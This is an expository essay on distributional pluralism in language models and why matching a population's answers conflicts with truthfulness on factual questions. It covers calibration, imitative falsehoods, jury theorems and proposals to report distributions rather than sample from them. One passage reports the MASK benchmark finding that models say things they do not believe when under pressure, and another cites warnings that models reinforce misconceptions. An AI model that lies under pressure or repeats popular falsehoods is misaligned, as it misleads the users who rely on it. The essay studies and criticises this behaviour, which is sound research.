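# Distributional Pluralism and Truthfulness on Factual and Scientific Questions

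## What matching a population means and what truthfulness means

A language model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group of people if, when asked the same question many times, it gives each answer about as often as members of the group do. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, introduced the term in 2024 to describe one way a model can reflect disagreement among people. The idea is easy to accept for questions of taste or politics, at least for some purposes. It is harder to accept for questions of fact, because large groups of people hold false beliefs, and a model that matches such a group will state those beliefs about as often as the group does.

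### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next in a text. After "Paris is the capital of", nearly all the probability goes to "France". The software picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. It usually picks at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, so an answer with probability 0.3 appears in about three conversations out of ten. Engineers can also set the software to always pick the most likely piece, so that the same question gets the same answer each time.

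The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict a huge collection of human text as well as it can, and it predicts best when its probabilities equal the frequencies in that text. They then train it on examples of good replies and reward it for replies that people prefer. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that a reward attaches to a single reply, never to a spread of replies. Rewards therefore pull probability towards the highest-scoring reply, which tends to narrow the variety the model learned from human text. Developers usually limit this with a penalty that keeps the model from straying too far from its pretrained state.

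### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that standard training fits a model to an average human preference and treats the variation around it as noise. They defined three ways a model could do otherwise. An example from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, helps distinguish them. Suppose people are asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, and some want to expand them broadly, some want to expand them with exemptions, and some want to leave things as they are.

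A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers, so it would lay out the three positions, perhaps in one combined reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism takes on whatever perspective someone specifies. If told to give priority to people with limited mobility, it would argue consistently from that priority.

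Distributional pluralism needs a reference population, the group of people whose answers the model should match. A model $M$ is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population $G$ when, for every question $x$ and every answer $y$,

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x).$$

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and the right side is the probability that a member of the population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, a model that matches them gives those positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its replies. Any one reply may contain only one position. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the same definition without symbols. If 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model produces that opinion 70% of the time.

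In practice the match is approximate, since surveys only estimate what a population thinks. Varied answers are not evidence of a match, because a model that matches a population in near-total agreement should give nearly the same answer every time. A model can also match a population overall without matching the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' views still produces the correct overall figure of 50%.

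The usual scores can also hide a missing view. Total variation distance, a common one, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the population's. If a group splits 70, 20 and 10% and a model answers 70, 30 and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the view held by one person in ten. This omission is serious on a question about streets, but it could be an improvement on a question of fact, where the missing tenth may be mistaken. The score is the same in both cases.

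### What the matching was for

Sorensen and colleagues wanted distributional pluralism for work in which a model stands in for a population, such as simulating many individuals, piloting surveys before recruiting human respondents, designing surveys, and studying the internet as a cultural artifact. False beliefs are part of the data in all of these uses, and a simulated public without misconceptions would represent any real public poorly.

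They acknowledged three limits. A model that answers in proportion will often repeat a common opinion even when it is harmful, though they thought restricting the model to reasonable answers might help. Random variation is also undesirable where an operator needs tight control, as in customer support. Someone also has to choose the population in advance, and they asked which population a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT should match but did not answer. Two years later, Ziems and colleagues still described the question of whose values a model should follow as unaddressed.

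Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the form of pluralism and the kind of population they studied, which gave 38 entries because some papers counted more than once. Of these, 18 concerned the distributional form, 16 the steerable and 4 the Overton. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), most existing work audits how far models are from human opinion, and few papers try to move a model's output towards a human distribution. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish finding out what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs, which matters a good deal for questions of fact. Someone building a simulation can stop at the first task, but someone building an assistant has to do both.

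### When users take the answer as an assertion

A researcher who samples a thousand answers from a model can see how they are distributed, but a person who asks an assistant a question gets one answer, with no sign that it is only a sample. Wagner and Abend observe that a model matched to a population states one position with full confidence and leaves out the rest, so that if a tenth of the population believes the Earth is flat, roughly one user in ten will be told that it is. Their objection holds even where every opinion is legitimate, because a single reader never sees the plurality that the model is supposed to represent.

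Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot asserts things, as a doctor does when she says "it's cancer". *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists many authors who think it does. It also gives the standard objection that asserting means deciding to say something that does or does not match what one believes, and it is far from obvious that language models decide or believe anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) proposes an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", and treats at least some chatbots as edge cases. The conflict between matching a population and truthfulness probably doesn't depend on who is right. It arises as long as users take the reply as an account of how things are, as people who ask an assistant about a drug or a tax rule generally do.

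### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that mistakes a plane for a bird and reports a bird is honest but not truthful.

Evans and colleagues argue for truthfulness as the standard to enforce. An inspector can apply it without establishing what an AI system believes, which may be impossible if nobody can interpret the system. It also closes a loophole in which a system rewarded both for being honest and for stating some convenient falsehood can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Since nobody knows every truth, their working rule forbids only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. A popular misconception that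 any good encyclopedia corrects seems to be a clear case.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured accuracy and honesty separately. They treated a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure to lie, then tested the model in situations that gave it a reason to say something else. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty mainly to design choices and later training, so the negative correlation does not show that more computing power necessarily makes models less honest. Still, the results mean that a high score for factual knowledge cannot be taken as a sign of honesty.

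A model that matches a population does badly on both truthfulness and honesty. It is untruthful whenever it samples a false answer. Its honesty is harder to judge because it isn't clear that the model has a belief to be honest about. Ren and colleagues ask a question three times in neutral terms and record no belief if the answers conflict. A model that matches an evenly divided public on a yes-or-no question would give conflicting answers three times in four. But if the model consistently relies on the correct fact elsewhere, each false answer it samples contradicts its own belief.

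Truthfulness is the more useful notion for the rest of the argument. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines it strictly, counting an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, so the benchmark also scores how informative the answers are. Claims that hold only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", count as false however many people believe in astrology.

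### Imitative falsehoods

Some false answers come from poor learning. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14812. The correct product is 152,643. That mistake hardly appears in human text, and a model that had learned multiplication better would not make it.

Other false answers arise because a model has learned its training text well. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis, which is a common misconception. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer the model gives because it is likely in the training text. Better imitation should make these errors more frequent, and the largest models in their tests were generally the least truthful, though Ren and colleagues note that still larger models have since reversed the trend.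 In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) warn of a risk that imitative systems will reinforce common misconceptions and lock their users into them, but they do not measure it.

Imitative falsehoods arise from the same mechanism that makes distributional pluralism possible. Sorensen and colleagues explain that pretraining encourages a model to give an answer in proportion to how often the writers of its training text gave it. A model that produces an imitative falsehood is thus roughly matching a population that nobody chose, the people who happen to write on the internet.

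It is rough because what people write is a skewed record of what they think. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Dominant perspectives also take up more than their share of the text. A survey with careful sampling and weighting corrects for much of this, so a model matched to survey results would reflect what people think more accurately than one trained only on web text. It would still repeat the belief about knuckles, but at the rate people hold it.

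### Two senses of calibration

The same conflict arises with the word "calibrated," which has two meanings. Forecasters are calibrated if their stated confidence matches results, so that it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. A model that meets this standard is calibrated to the truth. Sorensen and colleagues also call a distributionally pluralistic model well calibrated, but they mean that the probability it gives to an answer equals the share of people who choose that answer, which is calibration to a population.

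If 70% of people believe a false claim, a model calibrated to the population must affirm it with probability 0.7. Calibration to the truth requires that about 70% of all the claims to which the model gives probability 0.7 be true, which doesn't determine the probability it should give any single claim. A model could be calibrated in both ways on every question only if public opinion were also calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the claims that 70% of people believe were true, and there is no general reason to expect that.

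Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that the two senses can give different results. They took pairs of sentences for which people disagree about whether one follows from the other, with a hundred human judgments on each pair, and built an "oracle" that reports the exact share of people who chose each label. They then scored it in the forecaster's sense, treating the majority label as correct. The oracle's error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model, because its top label was always counted as correct but its confidence in that label was only the share of people who chose it.

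Baan and colleagues conclude that where people inherently disagree, a model should be judged against the full spread of human answers. That is reasonable for judgments about language, where it is hard to define the right label except as the one competent readers choose. It doesn't carry over to questions about arthritis. Wagner and Abend object to the underlying assumption that the proportion of people who choose an answer is the probability that it is correct.

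A model can match what a population believes or keep to what the evidence supports, but when many people are wrong about a fact, a direct answer can't do both. Simulating a population requires matching its beliefs, including the false ones, but an assistant that did this would misinform a predictable share of the people who rely on it.

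## Formal analysis of sampling, predicting and reporting

Simple algebra shows how much accuracy a model loses by matching a population's distribution of answers, and why ordinary training tends to produce that match. Take one question with a fixed list of possible answers. Let $p(y)$ be the share of the reference population that gives answer $y$, let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives it, and let $c$ be the correct answer.

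### Why training produces a match

Pretraining adjusts a model to minimise a quantity called cross-entropy. For every answer in the training data, the model incurs a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer, so a common answer that the model treats as unlikely is costly. If the data are answers from the population, the average loss is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

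The first sum on the right is the entropy of the population's answers, which stays the same whatever the model does. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is never negative. Since $\log t \le t-1$ for every positive number $t$,

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right) \;\le\; 0,$$

and both sides reach zero only when $q(y)=p(y)$ for every answer. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the population exactly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using this property directly, by training a model on more text from the people it should represent.

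On a question of fact with correct answer $c$, a perfectly matched model has $q(c)=p(c)$, so it is exactly as likely to be right as a randomly chosen member of the population. If 30% of people give the correct answer, the model gives it 30% of the time, even if it learned enough elsewhere to work the answer out.

A model that answers correctly more often than the population has a higher loss than one that matches the population. Suppose 80% of people give the correct answer and 10% give each of two wrong or empty answers. A model that matches these frequencies has a loss of 0.64 (in natural logarithms). A model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has a loss of 0.94, and one that never gives the other answers has an infinite loss. Any improvement on the population's accuracy has to come from different data or from a different objective later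 in training.

### The cost of being right

How far must a model depart from the population to be more accurate? Total variation distance gives a simple answer because it has a second form. Collect all the answers that the model gives more often than people do. Both distributions add up to one, so the model's total excess on those answers equals its total shortfall on the rest, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation distance. No other set of answers shows a larger gap, so

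$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \max_A \,|q(A)-p(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of answers. The correct answer on its own is one such set, which means that

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \ge q(c)-p(c).$$

If a model is more accurate than the population, the distance between their answer distributions is at least the difference in accuracy. For example, if 40% of people give the correct answer and a model gives it 95% of the time, the distance is at least 0.55. It is exactly 0.55 if the model gives no wrong answer more often than people do.

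*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) measured this distance on survey questions about politics, culture and books. The best model was 0.23 away from the human answers on average, and a baseline that spread its answers evenly over the options was 0.36 away. By comparison, a distance of 0.55 would look like a very poor match.

The bound also holds for averages over many questions. If a developer scores a model on a mix of opinion and factual questions, its matching score on the factual ones will therefore fall by at least the margin by which it is more accurate than the public. No training method can avoid this, because the bound follows from arithmetic on the two distributions. The loss is small where people are well informed, and no more than 0.03 where 97% of them know the answer. A developer could reduce it by choosing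 a reference population that knows more, such as geologists for questions about rocks, but the model would then no longer represent the public.

### Estimating, predicting and reporting

Wagner and Abend trace much of the confusion about model probabilities to researchers treating three tasks as one. When estimating a distribution, the model should give each output as often as the source of its data does. When predicting an answer, it should return the one response most likely to be right or useful. When reporting probabilities, it should state how likely the possible outcomes are.

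They illustrate the difference with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that estimates the distribution of text about coin tosses will learn how often people write "heads", which may be a poor guide to this coin. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models lean towards heads even when the prompt describes a fair coin. A model that has to predict the toss should always say "heads", which would be right 60% of the time. If it said "heads" in 60% of its replies, it would be right 52% of the time, since $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. A model that reports should say that heads has a 60% chance.

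The same words can call for different tasks depending on how the prompt frames them. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that completes text should give "are" a probability that roughly matches how often writers use it there. When a user quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, the best reply is always "are". Wagner and Abend therefore expect the probability of "are" to differ between the two cases. They criticise Hu and Levy, who expected it to be identical and treated the gap they found as a weakness of prompting.

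On this account, most questions people ask an assistant are prediction tasks, but distributional matching treats them as estimation tasks. Sampled answers would reflect the probabilities of events only if the model's internal estimate were correct and the model gave answers in proportion to it. Answering in proportion to an estimate is a poor policy for anyone who wants to be right as often as possible. Reporting removes the need for proportional answers, because stating the estimate is itself the accurate reply, but a misinformed model will still report the wrong probabilities.

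### The flat-Earth example

Wagner and Abend apply the argument to a question with a settled answer. They use rounded figures from a 2022 survey of American adults, in which about 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were unsure. Since a model that matches these figures asserts a flat Earth in one conversation in ten, someone who asks in ten independent conversations will hear it at least once with probability

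$$1-0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

They compare this with a model that always replies that most people believe the Earth is round, as the scientific evidence indicates, while a minority believes it is flat.

They object that one sampled answer hides the plurality of views, and they also argue that the share of people who believe something is not the probability that it is true. A model trained on the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% chance just because a tenth of the public believes in it. A model can meet the first objection but not the second. If it told every user that the Earth is 80% likely to be round and 10% likely to be flat, it would show them the range of opinion but give them a badly wrong estimate.

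Setting the software to return only the matched model's most likely answer works when the majority is right, as it is about the shape of the Earth. But if 60% of people hold a false belief, the model will state it in every conversation, whereas sampling would produce the truth in 40% of them.

### Belief shares as probabilities

The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, quantifies the second objection. It is the squared difference between the probability assigned to a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. Suppose 60% of people hold a false belief and 40% hold the true one. A model that uses these shares as its probabilities assigns 0.4 to the true belief and scores $(0.4-1)^2=0.36$. A forecaster with no information who assigns 0.5 to each belief does better, scoring 0.25.

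One bad score doesn't make a forecaster miscalibrated, since even good forecasters give low probabilities to some things that happen. The problem appears over many questions. Take all the claims that 60% of people believe, and let $r$ be the share of those claims that are true. Anyone who gives each of them the probability $f$ has an average score of

$$r(f-1)^2+(1-r)f^2 = (f-r)^2 + r(1-r),$$

which is lowest when $f=r$. The right probability for a claim of this kind is therefore the track record of such claims, and the 60% matters only as a means of picking them out. If just half of them are true, a model that says 0.6 does worse than a coin. It beats the coin only if $r$ is above 0.55.

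How often 60% majorities are right has to be measured, and it presumably varies by subject. People are probably better judges of whether it rained yesterday than of what causes arthritis. A model that converted the share of people who hold a view into a probability in the same way for every subject would be overconfident about some and underconfident about others.

### When the majority is more reliable than its share

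The majority's track record can also be much better than its share suggests. If 101 people judge a claim independently and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. An observer who sees them split 61 to 40, and has no other reason to favour either side, should put the odds in favour of the 61 at $(0.6/0.4)^{21}$, or about 5,000 to one. A 60% probability, taken directly from the split, would be far too low.

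Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. Wagner and Abend cite the theorem to argue against reading the share of judges who choose an answer as the probability that it is correct, though they add that the effect holds only in some domains.

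Shared misconceptions violate the second premise. Most people who think that cracking knuckles causes arthritis heard it from others who had also heard it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, as in a secret ballot, if the voters saw the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts.

For example, suppose each person has a 0.7 chance of answering correctly on the 80% of questions that are straightforward, but only a 0.2 chance on the other 20%, which involve a common misconception. Average competence is still $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.2=0.6$, as before. But a large crowd's majority will be right on nearly all of the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all of the others, so it will be right about 80% of the time, and adding people will not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves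 more generally that, however many voters there are, the majority's error rate cannot fall below the probability of circumstances in which the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The same paper expresses the loss as an effective number of voters. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between two people's chances of being right, $n$ people carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

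independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\gamma$. In the example above $\gamma$ is one sixth, so a crowd of any size is worth at most six independent people.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect in language models, which learn from overlapping text. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences, and a label counted as correct if it matched the one most of a hundred human annotators had chosen. By the formula, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one.

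Kohli's standard is itself a majority opinion, so the test shows correlation but gives little evidence about truth. Legal questions with fixed answers come closer to testing truth. When models answered a question about Colombian law wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

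An observer can therefore learn little about the truth from a 60% share alone. The share may come from many independent and slightly reliable judgments, in which case the majority is almost certainly right, or from one mistake that many people picked up from the same source. The observer needs information from outside the poll to tell which.

### Disagreement among annotators

The strongest case for treating population shares as the right target comes from research on how people label text. Baan and colleagues (2022) proposed judging a model against the full distribution of human labels. For each sentence pair, they measure the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each label.

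They supported this with an experiment on temperature scaling, a standard correction that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities using a single constant. It cut the forecaster's kind of calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After the correction, the model was badly off on fewer items, but it also matched people almost exactly on fewer items. This suggests that the usual calibration score can mislead developers about whether a model reflects how people read a sentence.

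Their argument assumes that an item has no single correct label. They model annotators as drawing labels from a shared distribution, and in this model that distribution is all there is to know about the item. Wagner and Abend object that the share of annotators who choose a label is not the probability that the label is correct. This objection therefore applies only to questions whose answers can be correct regardless of what annotators say, such as what causes arthritis.

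Two years later, much of the same team drew the distinction themselves in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024). They point out that researchers read the same output probabilities in two ways, as the model's confidence that it is right and as the variation among people. If a model gives two answers equal probability, a reader can't tell whether people are evenly split or the model is uncertain. They note that even the textbook explanation of calibration is ambiguous. Events with a probability of 70% should happen about seven times in ten, but the event may be a person choosing the label or the model getting it right.

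They propose representing each quantity separately. The output probabilities should reflect human variation, and another part of the system, such as a module trained to predict the model's errors, should estimate how reliable the model is on the question. The system could then abstain when its estimated reliability is low. This helps only partly with questions of fact. If the system samples its answers from probabilities that reflect human variation, it will still tell some users that the Earth is flat, unless the error module leads it to abstain.

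Baan and colleagues also mention a distinction between data sets that record people's various beliefs and data sets whose instructions prescribe one consistent view. In a prescriptive data set, disagreement is an error by definition. Fact-checking fits the prescriptive kind better, which suggests that the dispute is partly about which questions belong in which kind of data set.

Wagner and Abend also criticize Meister and colleagues, who they say assume that matching human variation is desirable in itself. This seems unfair to a benchmark built for simulation. Meister and colleagues aim to reproduce a group's opinions, and they state that simulated survey responses have no single correct answer. They want to measure the share of the group that holds each opinion, which would be confused with the truth only if someone read it as the probability that the opinion is correct.

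### Whether calibrated models must hallucinate

A related dispute concerns Kalai and Vempala's (2023) *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which proves a lower limit on how often a calibrated model states plausible falsehoods (hallucinations). A model is calibrated in their sense if the pieces of information it generates with probability $z$ each make up, on average, a share $z$ of naturally occurring language. This is close to calibration to a population, with a body of text as the population, but it is weaker than an exact match because it allows averaging over groups of statements.

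The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a named person had for lunch on a given Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. The proof uses an old statistical result: the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next fact will be new. If half of all such posts appear once in the training text, about half of the next batch will be new, and a calibrated model has to put about half of its probability on statements it hasn't seen. It has no means of separating the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous. For any person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Nearly all of that probability therefore falls on falsehoods, and

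$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration}.$$

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no false statements. The errors they analyze therefore differ from imitative falsehoods, and arise even when the population being matched is always right. A model that matched error-free text exactly would make no errors, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that an exact match would require a prohibitive amount of data. That paper discusses popular misconceptions under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" but does not analyze them formally, because the mechanism is obvious.

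The assumption limits what the theorem implies about truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, state that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. A "fact" is any statement that the source of the text can produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, everything in Wikipedia counts as factual. If the source sometimes produces the claim that the Earth is flat, a model that repeats it has not hallucinated in this sense.

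Wagner and Abend reject the premise that a model which generates answers ought to be calibrated in this way. A model that is 70% confident in an answer doesn't have to give it in 70% of its replies to be calibrated to the truth, and it is most accurate if it always gives that answer. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an experimental follow-up to Kalai and Vempala, makes the mix-up they describe. It explains calibration as the proportion of statements that are factual, which is the weather forecaster's meaning and differs from the definition in the theorem.

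But the criticism goes too far as a reading of Kalai and Vempala. They write that prediction and generation have different requirements, and that readers should not conclude from their result that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and colleagues also show why pretraining leads to hallucination. Their measure of miscalibration equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss as one scales the probabilities of the likelier statements up or down, so a model at a minimum of the loss has almost no miscalibration.

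Giving up calibration does not by itself remove the problem either. Das and Srivastava prove that, under the framework's assumptions, any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not. More data alone does not eliminate this. To avoid hallucinating about arbitrary facts, a model has to keep to statements in its training data or abstain.

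Despite their disagreement, both sides agree that cross-entropy training pushes a model to match its training text, that this produces some false statements even when the text is error-free, and that an assistant need not keep the resulting probabilities. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Wagner and Abend regard this loss of calibration as the natural result of training a model to give its best answer.

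### Reporting the distribution instead of sampling from it

Wagner and Abend themselves propose second-order prediction, in which the model states probabilities in its reply. The reply can then give separate figures for how likely a claim is to be true and how many people believe it, which a single set of output probabilities cannot distinguish. For example, it can include the fact that the Earth is round, with no serious doubt, and the fact that about a tenth of American adults said in 2022 that it was flat. Every user gets the same information.

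The trade-off bound does not constrain a report, because a report is not meant to satisfy the definition of distributional pluralism. A model that always gives the reply above has a large distance from the population, since hardly anyone in the population would answer that way. The model describes the population's distribution in its reply rather than matching it through the frequency of its replies, so a reader can check the description against the survey.

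Reports also fit the training methods developers already use. Rewarding single replies makes a model's answers less varied, but the best single reply can be a report that gives the full distribution. A developer could score the stated probabilities with the Brier rule, under which a model gets the best average score by stating the true frequencies.

Current grading tends to discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, with one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. At $t=0.9$ a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.9. The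 rule rewards a model for knowing its own reliability, though the model still gives an answer rather than a full report.

The best evidence that models can report distributions they can't sample from comes from Meister and colleagues. They told models the bias of a coin and asked for a simulated flip. The probabilities the models gave to "heads" and "tails" were far from the stated bias, but the models did much better when they wrote out the probabilities or produced a run of 30 flips. The pattern held on survey questions, where GPT-4's average distance from human opinion was 0.55 for its output probabilities, 0.28 for a written sequence of 30 answers and 0.23 for a stated distribution. Across five models, the error was 9% to 44% larger for sequences than for stated distributions. Some of that gap comes from using only 30 answers, since 30 draws from the true distribution gave an average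 distance of 0.115.

These results come from 2023 and 2024 models answering questions of opinion. They show that reporting a population's views is easier than imitating them, but not whether the probabilities that models state for facts are right. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, although they cite work in which stated probabilities did better than output probabilities. They attribute the poor calibration to limits in the models' knowledge, which better training can reduce, rather than to a flaw in the method. That seems fair when a model estimates what share of people hold a belief, which it can learn from surveys. When it estimates whether a contested claim is true, its report is only as good as its grasp of the evidence, and a model that has learned a misconception will give it a high probability.

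A researcher who wants to pilot a questionnaire on a thousand simulated respondents needs a thousand sets of answers, including the mistaken ones, and a description of the distribution doesn't provide them. This is easy to solve for a single multiple-choice question, because the model can state the share of respondents who would choose each option and a random number generator can then draw the answers. Meister and colleagues say that existing simulations don't work this way, but that their results suggest it may be worth trying.

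Reporting a distribution becomes harder when the same respondent answers several questions. Someone who believes the Earth is flat is more likely than others to distrust NASA, and drawing each answer separately from its own distribution would lose that connection. To keep it, the model would have to state the share of people with each combination of answers, and 20 questions with four options each have more than a trillion combinations. Open-ended answers have no fixed list of options. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that listing outputs with their probabilities becomes impractical for long texts, and suggest first drawing a high-level attribute, such as a persona, and then generating the text from it. The model is sampling again in that second step, and if it simulates the public faithfully, it will produce the public's false beliefs.

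## Proposals to match populations only on questions of value

Distributional matching reproduces a population's misconceptions, which is necessary for simulating the public but makes an assistant worse, so anyone who wants to keep it has to limit its use. A developer could remove unreasonable answers and match the population on the rest. Another option is to give one correct answer to questions of fact and match the population only on questions of value, whose answers depend on what a person considers good, fair or important. A developer could also allow matching only in output labeled as a simulation.

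### Filtering out unreasonable answers

Sorensen and colleagues suggest the filter themselves, borrowing it from Overton pluralism. Whether it would keep falsehoods out depends on what counts as reasonable. They define an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The Overton window for a question is the set of its reasonable answers, and developers may impose further restrictions, for instance for safety.

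Under each definition, an answer needs to pass only a test of evidence or a test of popularity, not both. A false belief that 40% of people hold is therefore reasonable, however strong the evidence against it, and a false belief that nearly everyone holds is correct. If scientists then verify the opposite, the question has two contradictory correct answers. On a literal reading, the filter would remove a verified truth that hardly anyone accepts, because the definition of a reasonable answer requires inconclusive evidence and the evidence for that truth is conclusive.

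Sorensen and colleagues probably didn't intend this. They introduce the window for questions that have no single established correct answer, which suggests looking for a correct answer first and using the window only if there isn't one. Read that way, the definitions exclude a popular falsehood if someone has verified the truth and verification outranks popularity, though the definitions themselves don't rank the two.

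One procedure they sketch also relies on popularity. Developers would survey a population, group similar replies, poll people again about which ones are reasonable, and keep those above some minimum level of support. A 5% threshold would keep the claim that the Earth is flat, which about a tenth of American adults endorsed in the 2022 survey. A 15% threshold would remove it, but also every moral or political position that fewer than 15% of people hold, and those are the positions pluralists most want to protect.

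A threshold can even make a particular false answer more common. Suppose 40% of people give the true answer to a factual question, 45% give a popular false one and 15% give a rarer false one. A threshold of 20% removes only the rarer falsehood. The model then divides its replies among the remaining 85%, so it gives the popular falsehood 45/85, or 53%, of the time. To remove that one too, a developer has to judge answers by the evidence. On a settled question of fact, this leaves only the true answer, which the model then gives every time.

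Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window could produce false balance. They suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer, but say that models in 2024 struggled to do this.

### One answer for questions of fact

Researchers more often assume this restriction to questions of value than argue for it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* presents pluralistic alignment as a departure from the usual assumption that every task has a single ground truth, and its examples are morality, political opinion, emotions and safety. Wu and Bodhwani describe the target throughout as human preferences, although their formula covers any question and any answer, including one about the shape of the Earth. Sorensen and colleagues write that there may be less need for pluralism where there is a single correct objective, but their examples are system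 efficiency and performance in a two-player game.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) gives a more explicit rule for when to adapt a model's advice, though it adapts to one person's values rather than a population's. A language model scores each query against 19 basic values from a psychological theory, giving 0 if a value is irrelevant, 0.5 if it is partly relevant and 1 if it is central. If every score is 0, as with a purely factual request, the system does not adapt the answer. Otherwise it multiplies each score by the weight the user puts on that value and steers the answer towards the two values with the highest results.

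The same gate could switch distributional matching on and off. But it would detect only whether a question involves values, so if a question also involved facts, the system would apply matching to the whole answer. Such mixed questions are probably common. In a sample of 10,000 real opening requests to a chatbot, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that a quarter of the requests for personal advice contained a conflict between values, and people who ask for advice about a job or an illness usually need facts as well.

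Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, use a similar division to grade answers on public issues in 14 languages. Annotators first label each issue "consensus" or "pluralism". An answer on a consensus issue must hold to the accepted position, while an answer on a pluralism issue must include the main perspectives without pushing one of them. The consensus label covers legal foundations, scientific certainty and ethical convention, and it can apply to a single region, so the scheme treats local agreement on a moral or legal matter the same way as a result in physics.

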